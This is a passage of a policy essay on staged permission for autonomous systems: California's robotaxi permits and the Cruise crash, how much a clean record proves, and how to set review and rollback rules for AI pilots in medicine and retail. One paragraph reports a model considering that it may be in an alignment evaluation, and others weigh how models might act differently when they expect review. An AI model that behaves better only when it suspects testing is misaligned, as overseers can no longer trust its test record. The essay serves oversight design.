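California has used staged permission for much longer. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit for self-driving cars. The first, introduced in 2014, lets a company test its cars on public roads with a trained driver ready to take over. The company must report collisions and, once a year, how often the driver had to take control or the software disengaged. Since 2018, a second permit has allowed testing with nobody at the wheel. To get it, a company must certify that the car can drive itself in the conditions it is meant for, keep a communication link to a remote operator, and give the police and fire services a plan for dealing with the car. The third permit lets the public use the cars. A separate state commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

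Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, obtained all three permits. In August 2023 the commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

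The DMV suspended both driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so it returned to the first stage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

The stages allowed the DMV to withdraw permission quickly, without a new law or a trial. However, the DMV took 22 days after the accident to suspend Cruise, partly because it depended on the company for information about what had happened. The accident also shows the limits of a good record. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, but they had rarely, if ever, had a person under them after a collision.

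### What a clean record proves

A short calculation shows how much evidence a clean record provides. Suppose an AI makes a harmful error in a fraction *p* of cases, and that cases are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without an error is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system's true error rate is 3%, the chance of 100 clean cases in a row is about 5%. After 100 clean cases, we can therefore rule out error rates above 3% with 95% confidence, because a worse system would probably have made at least one error. As a rule of thumb, after any reasonably large number of cases *n* with no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*.

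| Cases without an error | Error rate that remains possible | Errors this would mean in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The first and third rows match the ends of Nolla's first two stages. The second and fourth match the points at which Doctronic's AI can gain more freedom with a group of medicines. The rows show the best results the pilots could produce. A single error in 500 cases would raise the possible error rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

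The calculation also depends on reviewers noticing every error, and people who approve AI decisions often miss some. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands, the true error rate could be as high as 22% even if they found no errors in 100 cases.

Staging can reveal an AI's common errors but can't settle whether it will cause a rare disaster. Checking only a sample of its decisions also slows the collection of evidence. If Nolla reached the final stage, issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and had physicians check 100 of them, it would need 25 years to collect 30,000 checked cases. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill people no more often than American drivers do, a company would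 need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Evidence builds up faster for actions an organisation performs often. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers but too few to learn much about deaths. The shop from the kettle example could check 30,000 refunds in two months if it handled 500 a day. But it may delete a production database only once or twice a year, so an agent could never build up a useful record of deletions. For such rare actions, the shop has to rely on backups, limited access and a person's approval, even if the agent has done everything else well.

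### When a good record misleads

A record describes one version of a system. If Nolla replaces its model, it doesn't know whether the new one would have handled the first 500 patients as well. Running the new model on the old cases is a useful check, but it may miss some of the new model's errors. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher cited by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Requiring 500 new cases after every small update would discourage companies from fixing faults. A better rule would allow minor fixes after tests on old cases, but return a new model to the first stage.

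The cases an AI system handles can change while its software stays the same. An advertising campaign might bring Nolla patients with darker skin than those in its test photographs, or more people who mistake another condition for acne. A refund agent with a good record on refunds of up to £20 becomes a better target for fraud when the shop raises its limit to £200. Fraudsters choose the cases that the agent handles badly, so its past error rate is a poor guide to how it will do against them. In Utah, an outside team that tried to attack Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses, although the state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

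Some errors take a long time to appear. If a medicine slowly damages a patient's liver, renewing her prescription looks like a success for months. An organisation should count a case as clean only after enough time has passed for the harm to show. Suppose a pilot has 500 cases without a known error, but 350 of them date from the last two months and the harm takes two months to appear. Only 150 cases count, so the true error rate could be as high as 2% rather than 0.6%. Someone also has to look for the harm, because patients who don't connect a later illness with a renewal won't report it.

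A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases. A model that considers this possibility may still behave no differently. But if suspicion improves its behaviour, even 10,000 clean test cases show only how it behaves when it suspects a test.

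Real work is better evidence, provided the model can't predict which actions people will review. If its instructions include a line saying that a physician will approve each prescription, and the company removes that line in the second stage, the model's situation changes just as the review becomes weaker. The company should keep the instructions the same at every stage and choose the cases for review after the model has decided. This matters most for general-purpose agents, because an acne system with a short list of treatments and fixed rules has much less room to behave differently.

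### Setting the rules in advance

The people who run a staged scheme should fix the thresholds before they see any results. Otherwise a company can keep trying until it passes. Suppose the test is 100 clean cases in a row, and the company restarts the count after each error. An AI that gets 3% of cases wrong would pass after about 670 cases on average, although the test was meant to exclude it. The rules need to state which cases count, what an error is, how many attempts a company gets, and what would end the pilot. Utah publishes its agreements, and according to its FAQ, a pilot that misses a benchmark does not advance. The state tightened Doctronic's threshold partway through, which is much easier to defend than relaxing it.

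Someone other than the vendor has to judge the results. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its AI's recommendations, and Nonalgorithmic reports that the state's check of the company's figures relies on ten volunteer clinicians. Utah has asked for more from Nolla, including independent physicians in the first stage and outside auditors who test the system's safeguards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm its AI causes, which gives the company more reason to find errors early. Doctronic's terms, by contrast, cap damages and require arbitration, according to the JAMA Internal Medicine commentary.

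The office that approves these pilots is not neutral either, since its legal mandate is to foster innovation as well as protect the public. The medical board, which has been more sceptical, can only advise. Giving the board a veto over the move to the final stage would balance this, though physicians might also use it to block a competitor.

A return to full review should happen automatically. If managers have to decide after each incident whether it was serious enough, they will be under pressure to keep the service running. Nolla must report any critical failure or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The report pauses the AI's power to act alone, and physicians again review every prescription. This is faster than the DMV's response to Cruise, but it has the same weakness of relying on the company to report the incident. Pharmacists and patients should also be able to trigger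 the pause, and an unexpected fall in the agreement rate should trigger it too.

The rules should also cover gradual decline in the agent's accuracy. For example, the shop could let its agent pay refunds alone while employees check 100 a week, and return to full review if they find more than four errors in any week. If the agent's usual error rate is 1%, chance alone would trigger a return to full review less than once in five years. If the rate rose to 8%, the shop would have a 90% chance of noticing in the first week.

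None of this works unless enough people can still do the job by hand. If Nolla issued 10,000 prescriptions a month and two physicians each spent three minutes reviewing every one, returning to full review would take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time physicians. Few companies would keep seven physicians on standby. Nolla could stop accepting new patients instead, because most people with acne can wait. Doctronic needs staff or a partner clinic ready to take over, because a patient who has run out of heart medicine needs more right away.

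An organisation should therefore let its AI do only as much work alone as people could take back in time. If staff decided a random 5% of cases without seeing the AI's answer, they would stay in practice. The organisation would also learn how often people get such cases wrong, which it needs to know before it can say whether the AI is better.
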